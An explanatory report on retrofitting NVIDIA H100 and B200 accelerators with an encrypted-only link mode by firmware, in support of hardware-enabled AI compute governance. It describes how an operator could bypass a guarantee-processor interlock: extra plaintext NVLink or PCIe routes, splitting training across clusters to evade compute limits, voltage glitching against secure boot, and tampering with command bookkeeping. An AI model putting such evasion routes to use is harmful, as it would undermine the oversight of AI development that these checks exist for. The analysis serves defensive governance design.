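# Switching deployed AI accelerators to encrypted-only links by firmware update

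## What is an encrypted-only link mode, and why add one after sale?

AI accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100 (from the Hopper generation) and B200 (from its successor, Blackwell), are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. An accelerator receives data and instructions from a host processor, exchanges intermediate results with other accelerators, and reaches other servers through a network card. The connections that carry this traffic are called links, and the traffic is usually unencrypted (plaintext). Anyone who can tap such a link can read the data, and if they can also transmit on it, they can send the chip their own data and instructions.

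An accelerator in encrypted-only link mode does not send or receive unencrypted workload data over any link. Interest in this mode comes mainly from proposals to govern AI through its hardware. Some of these would attach a separate security processor to each accelerator to check how its owner uses it, but the check does little good if the owner can rewire the accelerator to bypass that processor. Data centres already hold many accelerators without such a processor. The practical question is whether NVIDIA could put those chips into an encrypted-only mode by updating their firmware, the low-level code that starts and manages a chip, much as it enabled an optional encrypted mode on Hopper chips after sale.

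### The parts of a server and the path of one batch

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) uses a test machine with a common layout, in which a host with two Intel Xeon processors is connected to eight B200 accelerators. The host runs the operating system and the driver that controls the accelerators. It connects to each accelerator over PCIe, the standard connection that also serves network cards and storage. The accelerators connect to each other over NVLink, NVIDIA's own faster connection, often through switch chips called NVSwitch. For an H100, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second and PCIe at 128. NVIDIA's NVL72 system extends NVLink across a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators.

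Most of these parts run their own firmware. On an NVIDIA accelerator, the main updatable image is called the VBIOS. The chip also contains small general-purpose processors for management and security (between 10 and 40, according to reports cited by Petrie and Aarne). Some of these make up the GPU System Processor, which receives the host's commands.

A batch of training text travels over the network from a storage server, through the host's network card and into the host's memory. The driver copies it over PCIe into the accelerator's memory, along with the commands for the computation. Each accelerator works on its share and produces gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Accelerators in the same server combine their gradients over NVLink. Accelerators in different servers send theirs over PCIe to a network card, across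 the cluster network to another card, and over PCIe to the receiving accelerator. From time to time, the updated weights go back over PCIe to the host, which saves them.

With encryption switched off, the batch and everything computed from it cross PCIe and NVLink in plaintext. Asad and Grunseid write that when a model is in use, the operator's system software or someone with physical access can likewise read prompts, answers and weights in host memory and on the links. Some operators encrypt traffic between servers, and modern network cards have circuits for this. But a network card can only protect data from the card onwards. Data still crosses PCIe between the accelerator and the card in plaintext, and NVLink traffic never reaches the card. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the H100, describes the PCIe link as open to tampering as well as snooping.

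### The interlock and the way around it

For governance, someone sending data to the accelerator unobserved is a bigger worry than someone reading the data. Petrie and Aarne want AI developers to be able to prove facts about their training runs, or commit to limits, without revealing their methods. Their design has two main components. A small, auditable guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's use and checks it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around the hardware reveals physical tampering or responds to it, if necessary by disabling the chip.

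If a guarantee processor only takes measurements from outside the accelerator, such as power consumption, an attacker may be able to falsify them. Petrie and Aarne's more robust version therefore places the processor on the data path, where they call it an interlock. In their description, data and instructions can enter the accelerator only through the interlock, so it can monitor or block them. One advantage is that monitoring what goes in and out of the accelerator doesn't require NVIDIA's design secrets.

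Their scheme for counting operations depends on that position. Each interlock keeps a log of how much arithmetic could have contributed to the data its accelerator holds. It attaches the log to any data the accelerator sends to another accelerator, whose interlock merges it with its own log. A rule that halts any workload at 10^26 operations could then apply across a whole cluster. But if two groups of accelerators have an extra connection that bypasses the interlocks, gradients can cross it with no log attached. The two groups could then train a single model using more than 10^26 operations in total while each group's count stays under the limit.

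Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for a retrofitted interlock, because operators can already swap in cards from other manufacturers. Current cards handle up to 100 gigabytes per second of traffic between servers, but they do not carry NVLink traffic or the data that the host sends directly to the accelerator over PCIe. Unless something else closes these ordinary connections, data can reach the accelerator without passing through the interlock.

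An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), already required that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check". In the fuller report of the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) conceded that a security processor on a separate chip has a major weakness, because someone who intercepts accelerators in the supply chain could end up with unrestricted ones. A footnote makes an exception for an accelerator cryptographically paired with its security processor so that the accelerator cannot operate without it.

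The other defence is a secure enclosure, which stops an attacker from reaching the wiring. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. This suggests a reason to add an encrypted-only mode. If an attacker got through the enclosure and rewired an accelerator that rejects plaintext, the new connection would be useless, because an ordinary host or a neighbouring accelerator at the other end would have no key.

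That holds only if the accelerator also restricts which devices get a key. If it agrees a key with any device that requests one, an attacker's host can still feed it data over an encrypted link. So the mode removes the plaintext route, and a separate rule has to tie the accelerator's keys to the guarantee processor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this combination. It suggests encrypting all outbound traffic from high-performance AI chips and limiting cluster size by controlling who receives the decryption keys.

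They also explain that if restrictions applied only to direct connections such as NVLink, an operator could send data over PCIe and through the host processor to other accelerators. Training would be slower but still possible. A few compromised devices might also be enough to pass averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. This is why the definition of the mode includes the words "any link", and why one would want the mode on every accelerator in a cluster.

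### Able to encrypt, encrypting by default, refusing plaintext

Discussions of accelerator security easily run together three different states. A chip that can encrypt has the circuits and firmware to protect a link when someone turns the protection on. A chip that encrypts by default arrives with the protection on, and its operator can turn it off. A chip that refuses plaintext has no setting within the operator's reach that brings unprotected traffic back. Only a chip that refuses plaintext is in an encrypted-only link mode. (Workload data here includes commands as well as training data and weights. It leaves out the opening messages in which two devices identify themselves and agree on a key, since some of those have to travel before any key exists.)

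NVIDIA's accelerators have a confidential computing (CC) mode, a setting that isolates a workload on the accelerator and encrypts its traffic with the host. Asad and Grunseid ran tests on all eight B200s in a machine with CC mode on, then repeated them with it off. On the accelerator's side, the two setups differed by one bit per chip, set through a hardware register. CC mode doesn't always protect every link. On the H100 it protects PCIe, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that traffic over NVLink between H100s is unprotected.

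An optional mode is enough for confidential computing, the purpose NVIDIA built it for, where a customer wants to keep data from the company that operates the server. The customer can check the chip's attestation, a signed report of its identity, firmware and settings, and withhold the data if the protection is off. In governance, the person to guard against is the operator, who may also own the data and has no reason to withhold it. An attestation can show that a declared training run took place with encryption on, but not that the same accelerators did nothing in plaintext the week before. Petrie and Aarne describe the same limit for verification software in general, which makes records of a workload harder to falsify but leaves developers free to run other software without those guarantees. Encryption by default would not change this, since an operator intent on evasion would switch it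 off.

### How the encryption works

The cipher on these links is AES-GCM, which hides data and also detects alteration. Both ends hold the same secret key. The sender uses AES, a standard cipher, to encrypt a running series of counter values rather than the data itself, and combines the result with the data. For block number i of a message,

ciphertext_i = plaintext_i ⊕ AES(key, nonce, i)

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The nonce is a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key. The receiver generates the same stream and applies ⊕ again, which restores the plaintext. Because the stream does not depend on the data, hardware can prepare it in advance and add very little delay. The sender also computes a short tag over the ciphertext, using a secret derived from the key. If a single bit changes on the way, the tag no longer matches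 and the receiver discards the message. A link that also tracks message counters can reject an old message that an attacker has recorded and sent again. The weak point is the nonce: a single reuse, Petrie and Aarne warn, could let an attacker work out secret key material.

Devices therefore use a fresh key, called a session key, for each period of communication. Each device has a long-lived public and private key pair, which it uses to establish the session key with a partner whose identity it can check. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol for forming a cluster, each guarantee processor generates a random session key, encrypts it with the approved recipients' public keys and sends it to them. Whoever controls that exchange knows which accelerators can communicate, and can exclude one by not sending it a key.

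### Four ways to modify an accelerator

Petrie and Aarne compare four routes: hardware integrated into new accelerators, hardware retrofitted to existing ones, new firmware, and new software. Their time estimates deserve some caution. Petrie and Aarne label several of the figures as rough, and they are arguing for a scheme they helped to design. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. O'Gara and colleagues are only partly independent, since Petrie is among them.

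A guarantee processor built into the accelerator's own chip offers the best security, because it is hard to cut off and nobody can divert the chip before the processor is added. But it needs the manufacturer's help, and Petrie and Aarne guess that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years. It also can't protect accelerators already sold, so by their estimates protected chips would take roughly four to eight years to displace the rest at the frontier. They wanted deployment by 2027 because they expected very large data centre construction between 2025 and 2030, and thought AI development after 2030 might still run on the same machines. A scheme that relies on new chips could miss much of that hardware.

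Retrofitted hardware avoids the wait for a new chip. The guarantee processor could go into a spare PCIe slot, or replace the network card or the server's management controller. But retrofitting also makes it easier for an attacker to separate the processor from the accelerator, which brings back the bypass problem.

Software that runs on the host can use the security features of existing processors to produce evidence about a workload. It is quick to deploy but weak on enforcement, because an operator who does not want to produce evidence can run other software.

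Firmware is also among the fastest routes, and it is harder to replace than software. Hopper chips have secure boot, a start-up check that allows only authenticated firmware to run, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). Secure boot does not stop every physical attack. Petrie and Aarne describe an attacker who disturbs a chip's voltage as it checks the firmware's signature, which can make a device without defences against this accept unauthorised firmware. Outside auditors would also find it harder to verify firmware on a proprietary chip than to verify a dedicated guarantee processor. Because secure boot requires firmware signed by the chip's maker, a third party could not install its own update without NVIDIA.

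An encrypted-only mode delivered by update would combine two of these routes. The guarantee processor would be retrofitted hardware, and new firmware would stop the accelerator from working with anything else. Petrie and colleagues outlined a similar idea in 2024, in which existing H100s would receive tamper-evident casings and new firmware to support governance rules. They called firmware on current chips a "faster but less secure option". Petrie and Aarne estimate that their whole system would take two to four years even by the faster routes, firmware or retrofit, if integration goes smoothly.

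Firmware cannot add circuits. The H100 has dedicated AES-GCM hardware for PCIe, built to meet commercial demand for confidential computing. Where a link has no such hardware, the accelerator would have to encrypt with its ordinary arithmetic units. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this takes about 75 operations per byte. For 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink traffic, that is about 7 × 10^13 operations per second, or around 3% of an H100's capacity. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it assumes that encryption would run efficiently on units designed for other work. They also point out that encrypting inside the programs that run on the accelerator would not solve the problem of transporting keys safely. An encrypted-only mode faces a further difficulty, because the operator normally chooses those programs and could choose ones that do not encrypt.

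## How was encryption switched on in NVIDIA chips that had already been sold?

NVIDIA has twice enabled encryption in chips it had already sold. It sold H100s for more than half a year before it offered customers confidential computing (CC) mode, and it sold B200 servers before they could encrypt NVLink traffic. In both cases the chips already contained the necessary circuits, and later firmware and drivers let owners use them.

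### From the first H100s to the general release

The H100 reached the market in late 2022, but NVIDIA's software did not support confidential computing until July 2023, according to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a technical page by the confidential computing company Edgeless Systems. NVIDIA had designed the chip to support the feature. In March 2023, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) gave a joint NVIDIA and Microsoft talk, *Hopper Confidential Computing*, explaining how the mode would work. They said the information an H100 reports about itself includes fuses that NVIDIA sets during manufacture, some of which enable confidential computing.

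Early access to the H100's confidential computing mode began in July 2023. The first edition of NVIDIA's deployment guide and its white paper, Nertney's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (2023), are both dated 25 July. NVIDIA wrote in a blog post on the release that it had needed to create new secure firmware and microcode (code for the chip's internal processors). It had also added confidential paths to the driver for CUDA, its software platform for accelerators, and set up a way to verify attestations. To use the mode, an H100 owner needed driver R535.86 and VBIOS 96.00.5E.00.01 or later.

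Sources disagree about when the general release followed, partly because several events went by that name. NVIDIA's *H100* page, a list of blog posts, dates the announcement to 25 April 2024. But on 15 November 2023, Microsoft had already invited customers of Azure, its cloud service, to sign up for H100 confidential virtual machines (*Preview*, 2023). Hande (2024) announced the finished Azure service in *General Availability* on 24 September 2024.

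NVIDIA formally released CC mode in February 2024, with CUDA 12.4 and driver 550.54.15, according to its release notes from that month (NVIDIA, 2024). *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2023) dates the guide's general-release revision to 23 February, while another edition, *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026), dates it to 22 February. NVIDIA publicised the release on its blog in April.

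The February release let each virtual machine use only one accelerator, which ruled out training jobs that spread across several. It also required owners to restart the virtual machine to get new encryption keys. By August 2025, NVIDIA listed only Protected PCIe (a Hopper mode for eight-accelerator servers) and Blackwell as unable to change keys during a session. This implies that NVIDIA had since added the ability to Hopper's single-accelerator mode, and that H100s therefore kept gaining functions well after they were sold.

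### Getting the new firmware

Some early H100s needed a VBIOS update as well as the new driver. In *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, an owner following the deployment guide could not get past the version check because the guide required VBIOS 96.00.68.00.00 and the owner's H100 had 96.00.30.00.01. Another poster had the same version and the same problem. A follow-up post reported that the hardware vendor had supplied the latest VBIOS, and a reply confirmed that owners should arrange all VBIOS updates through their vendor. Nobody in the thread said whether CC mode then worked.

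The required version varied between editions of the guide. In the edition for the general release, Nertney set the minimum at 96.00.5E.00.00 and told owners with older versions to contact NVIDIA. The version numbers are hexadecimal, so 5E is higher than 30 and lower than 68. The H100s in the thread were below both minimums.

In *VBIOS update on H100 (Intel TDX + H100)*, another owner with VBIOS 96.00.30.00.01 reported that the driver could not start the accelerator and that the system found no devices. The owner worried that a failed update might ruin an expensive card with no backup copy of its firmware, and asked for a way to avoid updating. The reply was that there was no workaround, but that the update was safe with the proper tools, which the seller of the card could provide.

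The owner then tried update tools from two server makers, HPE and Dell. Neither could read the card's firmware, and the HPE tool reported that it was meant for a different board. The owner also asked whether NVIDIA had added confidential computing to the H100 later. NVIDIA did add the firmware support later.

The forum threads show that not every owner can easily install an available update. They don't show how common the problem is, because there are only a few posters and people whose updates go smoothly have little reason to post. New firmware can also introduce faults. According to NVIDIA's notes, version 1.6.0 of the firmware for HGX Hopper, its eight-accelerator board, made an accelerator or NVSwitch more likely to disappear from PCIe when someone cycled the machine's power. A reboot brought it back, and version 1.7.0 fixed the fault.

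For driver 580.65.06, released with CUDA 13.0 in August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed the following firmware. The Hopper versions are minimums.

| Accelerator | Mode | VBIOS |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | CC mode, one accelerator per virtual machine | 96.00.D9.00.XX (HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0) |
| H20 | CC mode, one accelerator per virtual machine | 96.00.D0.00.06 |
| H800 | CC mode, one accelerator per virtual machine | 96.00.5E.00.02 |
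| Eight Hopper accelerators with four NVSwitches | Protected PCIe | 96.00.D9.00.XX (HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0) |
| B200 | CC mode, one accelerator per virtual machine | 97.00.C5.00.XX (HGX Blackwell firmware 1.2.0) |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | CC mode, one accelerator per virtual machine | 98.02.81.00.01 |

The H20 and H800 are Hopper chips that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. Their inclusion in the table matters for governance because it means that CC mode also works on accelerators sold to China. The H800's minimum is almost the same as the H100's was at early access in 2023, but the H100's has since risen considerably.

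Each minimum version applies to a particular software release. Hailu's *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* lists a tested Hopper server with driver 570.172.08 and VBIOS 96.00.CF.00.02, which is below the August 2025 minimum. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* also warns that owners using HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier.

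### Turning the mode on and off

To turn CC mode on, the owner needs both the right firmware and a host that can run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor shields from whoever operates the host. For the general release, NVIDIA listed two generations of AMD EPYC processors (Milan and Genoa) and one of Intel Xeon (Emerald Rapids). The owner also has to enable the feature in the server's start-up settings and install a suitable operating system. At first, AMD users following Nertney's guide for the general release had to patch and build their own version of the Linux kernel.

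An administrator then runs an NVIDIA script on the host to set the accelerator to "on", "off" or "devtools". The devtools setting is for developers who need to measure performance. It uses the same software paths as CC mode but disables the protections.

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that the script writes the setting to an EEPROM, a memory chip that keeps its contents without power. The server's management controller can also write the setting. The accelerator reads it at startup, so the mode stays the same through reboots and power cuts until someone changes it.

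The mode cannot change while the accelerator is running, so the script also resets the chip. During the reset, the firmware wipes the accelerator's memory and state, including any old session keys. It then sets up a hardware firewall against unauthorised access, and enables PCIe last so that nothing outside can reach the accelerator before these protections are in place.

Next, the operator starts a confidential virtual machine and assigns the accelerator to it. When NVIDIA's driver loads inside the virtual machine, it opens a session with the accelerator using SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. The driver can then encrypt data and commands before they cross PCIe. Programs can usually run unchanged. If the driver unloads, the session keys are lost, and the accelerator will not start another session until someone resets it. Nertney therefore tells users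 to keep the driver loaded even when the accelerator is idle.

The virtual machine's user should check the accelerator's attestation before giving it any work. The checking software verifies the accelerator's certificate with NVIDIA and confirms that NVIDIA has not revoked it. It then compares the signed measurements of firmware and settings with NVIDIA's reference values. The attestation report also records whether the mode is on, off or devtools.

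Even after this, a chip in CC mode accepts no work until the user marks it as ready. A successful attestation can do this automatically, but Nertney also gives a one-line command to do it, so a user could skip attestation. Users also decide what counts as a successful attestation. With one piece of sample code in the earlier guide, attestation succeeds whenever the software detects an NVIDIA accelerator and obtains its measurements.

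To turn CC mode off, the operator runs the same script with "on" changed to "off" and then does another reset. According to Nertney's instructions, this requires administrator rights on the host but not NVIDIA's approval.

### Several accelerators at once

In their March 2023 talk, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described a way to use several accelerators in CC mode. Hopper accelerators in the same virtual machine would share a session key, and the sending accelerator would encrypt its data before transferring it over NVLink.

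NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight accelerators and four NVSwitches in a server to one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts traffic with the host but leaves NVLink in plaintext. The June 2024 release notes already had a section on the mode (NVIDIA, 2024). When NVIDIA announced its general availability, with driver r570 and firmware 1.7.0 or later, it listed "NV Link encryption removed" among the changes and gave better performance as the reason. NVIDIA added instructions for several accelerators to the deployment guide on 25 February 2025.

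The administrator turns Protected PCIe on and off with a different option in the same script. An accelerator can be in CC mode or Protected PCIe mode, but not both. A Hopper owner can therefore encrypt the traffic of a single accelerator, or connect eight over NVLink and leave the traffic between them unencrypted.

Blackwell has encryption hardware for NVLink, but B200 owners had to wait for software that could use it. In August 2025, NVIDIA made CC mode generally available on the B200, but only for one accelerator per virtual machine, a limit it described as temporary. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight accelerators. NVIDIA staff replied that NVLink encryption for the B200 would come in a later release, announced in the driver release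 notes. A user later confirmed that eight-accelerator B200 systems were working with the 590 driver and "full NVLink encryption".

NVIDIA's later documents support that report. Nertney updated the deployment guide for Blackwell on 7 January 2026, and the April 2026 edition covers the B200 in single- and multi-accelerator setups. Nertney says the April edition changed only nomenclature, so multi-accelerator support probably dates from January or earlier. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers software list the same two setups. With that software, every accelerator on the host must be in CC mode, and in a multi-accelerator setup the operator must assign all of them to one virtual machine. NVIDIA also describes NVLink encryption across up to eight accelerators on its B200 and B300 boards.

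It is less clear which firmware the B200 needed for this. In August 2025, NVIDIA required HGX Blackwell firmware 1.2.0 for the single-accelerator mode. Nertney's April 2026 guide gives no minimum VBIOS for several accelerators and refers readers to NVIDIA's website for supported combinations. The forum user mentioned only the driver. Owners may have needed new firmware too. However, the driver alone may have been enough, since Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud note that on Hopper some of the chip's microcode comes with the driver package.

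The operator normally chooses the driver. If the encrypted-only restriction came only with a particular driver, the operator might be able to remove the restriction by loading an older one.

### How far the precedent goes

The Hopper H100 is good evidence that NVIDIA can turn on unused security hardware in chips it has already sold. H100s shipped with firmware too old for CC mode could gain it through an update, with no change to the chip. On the B200, a later release also extended encryption to another link, though the evidence for when and how this happened is weaker.

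The Hopper dates also give some idea of how long such work takes. CC mode reached early users about four months after the March 2023 talk and became generally available seven months after that. Instructions for Protected PCIe entered the deployment guide about a year later. NVIDIA had designed the H100 for confidential computing and had customers who wanted it, whereas an encrypted-only mode would probably start with less preparation, although it could reuse much of the existing code.

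Neither case shows that an update can make up for missing hardware. NVIDIA described encrypted NVLink transfers for Hopper in 2023, but Protected PCIe shipped without them. The B200, which has encryption circuits in NVLink itself, did get the feature. In August 2025, NVIDIA also still listed direct transfers between an accelerator and a network card as incompatible with CC mode, so a cluster that relied on these transfers would have to change how it moved data between servers.

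The precedent is weakest as a guide to forcing encryption on owners who do not want it. The owners in the forum threads wanted encryption and looked for the update themselves. An owner who did not want it could keep the old VBIOS, or install the new one and leave CC mode off. Even after CC mode was on, the host's administrator could turn it off with one command and a reset. An encrypted-only mode could use the same kind of stored setting, but the firmware would have to stop the administrator from changing it.

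## What must already be in the chip for a firmware update to work?

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that confidential computing relies on several features that NVIDIA added to the silicon. An encrypted-only mode would need most of these features, and firmware cannot add them to a chip that lacks them. The mode would also have to resist attempts by the chip's owner to bypass it.

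NVIDIA publishes little about how these features work. In the developer forum thread *About CE and SEC2*, a user asked what two of the components do. The reply was that confidential computing requires them and that NVIDIA does not document them further. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, gives the most detailed account. The researchers ran an H100 with a confidential virtual machine, modified NVIDIA's open-source driver code to record its exchanges with the chip, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They could not inspect the firmware inside the chip, so they inferred what some components do.

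### The security processors in an H100

NVIDIA burns a private key into fuses on each H100 during manufacture. Fuses are circuit elements that change permanently when written, so nobody can replace the key later.

When the chip powers on, a small processor called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from code in read-only memory. The Linux kernel documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the FSP as the hardware root of trust, where all later checks begin. Some boards also have an external Microchip security controller that checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP's read-only code checks it again.

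The driver then places firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the chip, in ordinary host memory. It sends the FSP the firmware's address, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP copies in a small first stage and verifies its signature. That first stage loads the main GSP firmware into the accelerator's memory, verifies it and starts it. The GSP then negotiates encryption keys with the driver.

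SEC2, another processor, is last in the chain of trust described in the NVIDIA forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*. The IBM and Ohio State researchers found evidence that SEC2 sets up the protected part of the accelerator's memory, checks signed commands, and wipes memory before reuse. It can decrypt data but not encrypt it. NVIDIA's patents also assign attestation to SEC2, whereas its 2023 talk assigned it to the FSP. The researchers suspect that NVIDIA moved attestation between the processors, and note that it stays inside the trusted part of the chip either way.

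Most of the data goes through the copy engines, which move blocks of memory on and off the chip. They have AES hardware for both encryption and decryption.

### An encryption engine for each link

Each link needs a hardware engine that can run AES-GCM at close to the link's speed. A slower engine delays traffic but does not weaken the protection. If a link has no engine, the firmware has to leave it in plaintext (which defeats the purpose of encrypted-only mode), switch it off, or encrypt its traffic with another part of the chip.

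On the H100, the copy engines encrypt PCIe traffic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* lists eight logical copy engines that support secure transfers. Each engine has one pair of keys for user programs and another for the driver's privileged code. Each pair has one key for data entering the chip and one for data leaving it, which makes 32 keys across the eight engines.

The device at the other end of the link must also be able to encrypt. In CC mode on the H100, the driver does this in software on the host processor. The newer PCIe standards, TDISP/IDE, move the work into hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the accelerator and the host processor must both support these standards, and that any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. Updating the accelerator alone would not be enough to use them.

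NVLink is the harder case, because Hopper lacks the NVLink encryption circuits that NVIDIA built into Blackwell.

### Could software replace a missing engine?

Petrie and Aarne's estimate that software could encrypt NVLink traffic with about 3% of an H100's capacity assumes 75 operations per byte. AES with a 256-bit key passes data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, or roughly 50 operations per byte, and the authentication tag adds about half as much again. The NVLink figure is then

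900 × 10^9 bytes/s × 75 = 6.75 × 10^13 operations/s

6.75 × 10^13 ÷ 1.98 × 10^15 ≈ 3.4%

where 1.98 × 10^15 is the number of operations an H100 can perform per second on 8-bit integers (int8). For PCIe, at 128 gigabytes per second, the same sum gives 9.6 × 10^12 operations per second, or about 0.5%. Petrie and Aarne's printed formula for PCIe contains a slip: it uses 3,000 gigabytes per second, the bandwidth of the accelerator's memory, which would give 11%. Their stated answer of 0.5% matches the correct PCIe speed.

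The bigger problem is that the int8 rate comes from the H100's tensor cores, which multiply and add matrices and can do little else. AES replaces bytes using a fixed table, rearranges them, and combines them with XOR. Tensor cores have no instructions for these steps, so the chip's ordinary integer units, which are far slower, would have to do them.

Petrie and Aarne do not give the ordinary integer rate, but we can estimate it from the chip's layout. The H100 used in eight-accelerator servers has 132 processing blocks, each able to execute 64 ordinary integer instructions per clock cycle. At about 1.8 billion cycles per second, that is roughly 1.5 × 10^13 instructions per second, less than a hundredth of the int8 rate.

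How much data this can encrypt depends on how many bytes each instruction can process. An ordinary instruction works on 32 bits, so it can process at most four bytes.

| Link | Operations needed per second | Share of int8 rate | Share of ordinary integer rate, one byte per instruction | Share of ordinary integer rate, four bytes per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10^13 | 3.4% | 450% | 113% |
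| PCIe, 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% | 64% | 16% |

The last column is optimistic. ⊕ can be applied efficiently to four bytes at a time, but the table step needs either a separate lookup for each byte or a long series of logical operations. Encrypting NVLink at full speed would therefore take more integer capacity than the H100 has, possibly several times more. The integer units are also needed for other work, such as calculating memory addresses for the training program.

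If the owner gave up a tenth of the integer capacity, software could, on these figures, encrypt 20 to 80 gigabytes per second, so NVLink would run more slowly than ordinary PCIe. A job that rarely uses NVLink might still run acceptably, since the overhead depends on the traffic actually sent. Training a large model across many accelerators would probably be too slow.

Encryption can also use memory bandwidth. If the chip stages encrypted data in its main memory, every byte sent or received needs one extra write and one extra read. At full NVLink speed, that adds 1,800 gigabytes per second of memory traffic, compared with the roughly 3,000 that Petrie and Aarne give for the H100's memory bandwidth. Keeping the staged data in on-chip cache would reduce this traffic.

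Even a fast enough program would face security problems. The operator's own programs run on the same integer units, so NVIDIA would have to keep the encryption keys away from them and stop them from sending unencrypted data. CC mode already restricts such transfers, but the restriction also hinders software encryption. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that in CC mode the arithmetic units cannot read or write outside protected memory, while the copy engines can do so only with encryption on. A program on the arithmetic units could encrypt data but could not itself place the result where another accelerator could collect it.

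NVIDIA's original plan for Hopper avoided this by having the copy engines encrypt NVLink transfers with their AES hardware. That is a better starting point for an update than software encryption. But NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption from Protected PCIe to improve performance, which suggests this method was also slow.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that an interlock without enough computing power could authenticate only a pseudo-random sample of the traffic. If a receiver checked 1% of messages and an attacker could not predict which, a stream of 1,000 forged messages would get through about once in 23,000 attempts. This could make it impractical to feed an accelerator unauthorised data. But it would not hide what the accelerator sends, so an unmodified chip could still receive its gradients.

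### Hardware that blocks plaintext

The chip needs hardware gates that firmware can close, because an encryption engine is of little use if data can bypass it. A host normally reads and writes an accelerator's control registers and memory directly, through address windows on PCIe. Firmware does not handle these accesses individually, so it cannot inspect each one and reject those in plaintext.

In the H100's confidential computing (CC) mode, one PCIe firewall blocks access to most control registers and another blocks the host from protected memory. A separate firewall stops other accelerators from reaching that memory over NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the chip disables JTAG, a hardware debugging interface.

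The IBM and Ohio State researchers tested the register firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte register window, four bytes at a time. With CC mode off, 7.94% of about 4.2 million reads returned non-zero values and 80.25% returned errors. With CC mode on, 99.78% returned zero, and 1,042 locations still returned non-zero values. The researchers asked NVIDIA what those locations do. They did not test which registers the host can still write to.

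They also found unencrypted information outside the firewalls. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GSP, but leaves most of their bookkeeping in plaintext in shared memory. An attacker who controls the host could change this bookkeeping to reorder, repeat or drop commands. That could undermine a guarantee processor whose checks rely on each approved command running once and in order, though it is not a practical way to carry gradients between accelerators. NVIDIA may be able to fix this with an update, since the researchers trace such leaks to older driver code that NVIDIA has to adapt piece by piece.

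If a link has no gate, the firmware may still be able to disable the whole link. That would satisfy the definition of an encrypted-only mode, but without NVLink an eight-accelerator server would be much less useful for training.

Firmware could only partially protect NVIDIA's previous generation, Ampere, because the chips had only some of the necessary hardware. NVIDIA wrote new firmware that turned the A100's protection for copyrighted video into a protected memory region for computation. This could keep data secret, but it could not protect the code or stop an attacker from altering the data. Azure offered the feature as a limited preview in 2022, and Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe its attestation as partial.

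### A secret key for each device

A guarantee processor must verify that it is exchanging keys with a genuine accelerator running the right firmware. Without a secret unique to each chip, an attacker could build a device that imitates an accelerator, collect the session keys, and pass data on in plaintext. A secret shared by every chip would add little protection, because extracting it from one chip would compromise them all.

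On the H100, the fused key supplies this identity. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the chip combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs attestation reports. The fused key certifies this signing key, and NVIDIA's certificates authenticate the fused key. Different firmware therefore produces a different signing key, so an accelerator running old firmware cannot sign reports as an updated one.

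Firmware cannot easily create such an identity after sale. NVIDIA could send each chip a secret in an update, but without an existing key it could not be sure that the recipient was a real accelerator or that nobody had copied the secret on the way. Petrie and Aarne describe one possible substitute, a physically unclonable function, which derives a secret from small manufacturing differences. Some versions use the pattern that appears in a chip's memory at power-on, which suitable firmware might be able to read. Someone would still have to record each chip's identity under supervision. NVIDIA already kept the public half of each H100's key to issue certificates.

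### Secure boot and rollback protection

Without secure boot, an owner could replace the new firmware with a version that permits plaintext. A firmware update cannot add secure boot, because the owner could also replace any signature check stored in replaceable firmware. The chip therefore needs fixed code that runs before any replaceable code and loads only firmware with an accepted signature.

NVIDIA says its data centre accelerators have authenticated their firmware since the Volta generation, three generations before Hopper. Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and defences against attacks that disturb a chip to make it skip a check. On Hopper and Blackwell, hardware also blocks changes to loaded firmware until the next reset.

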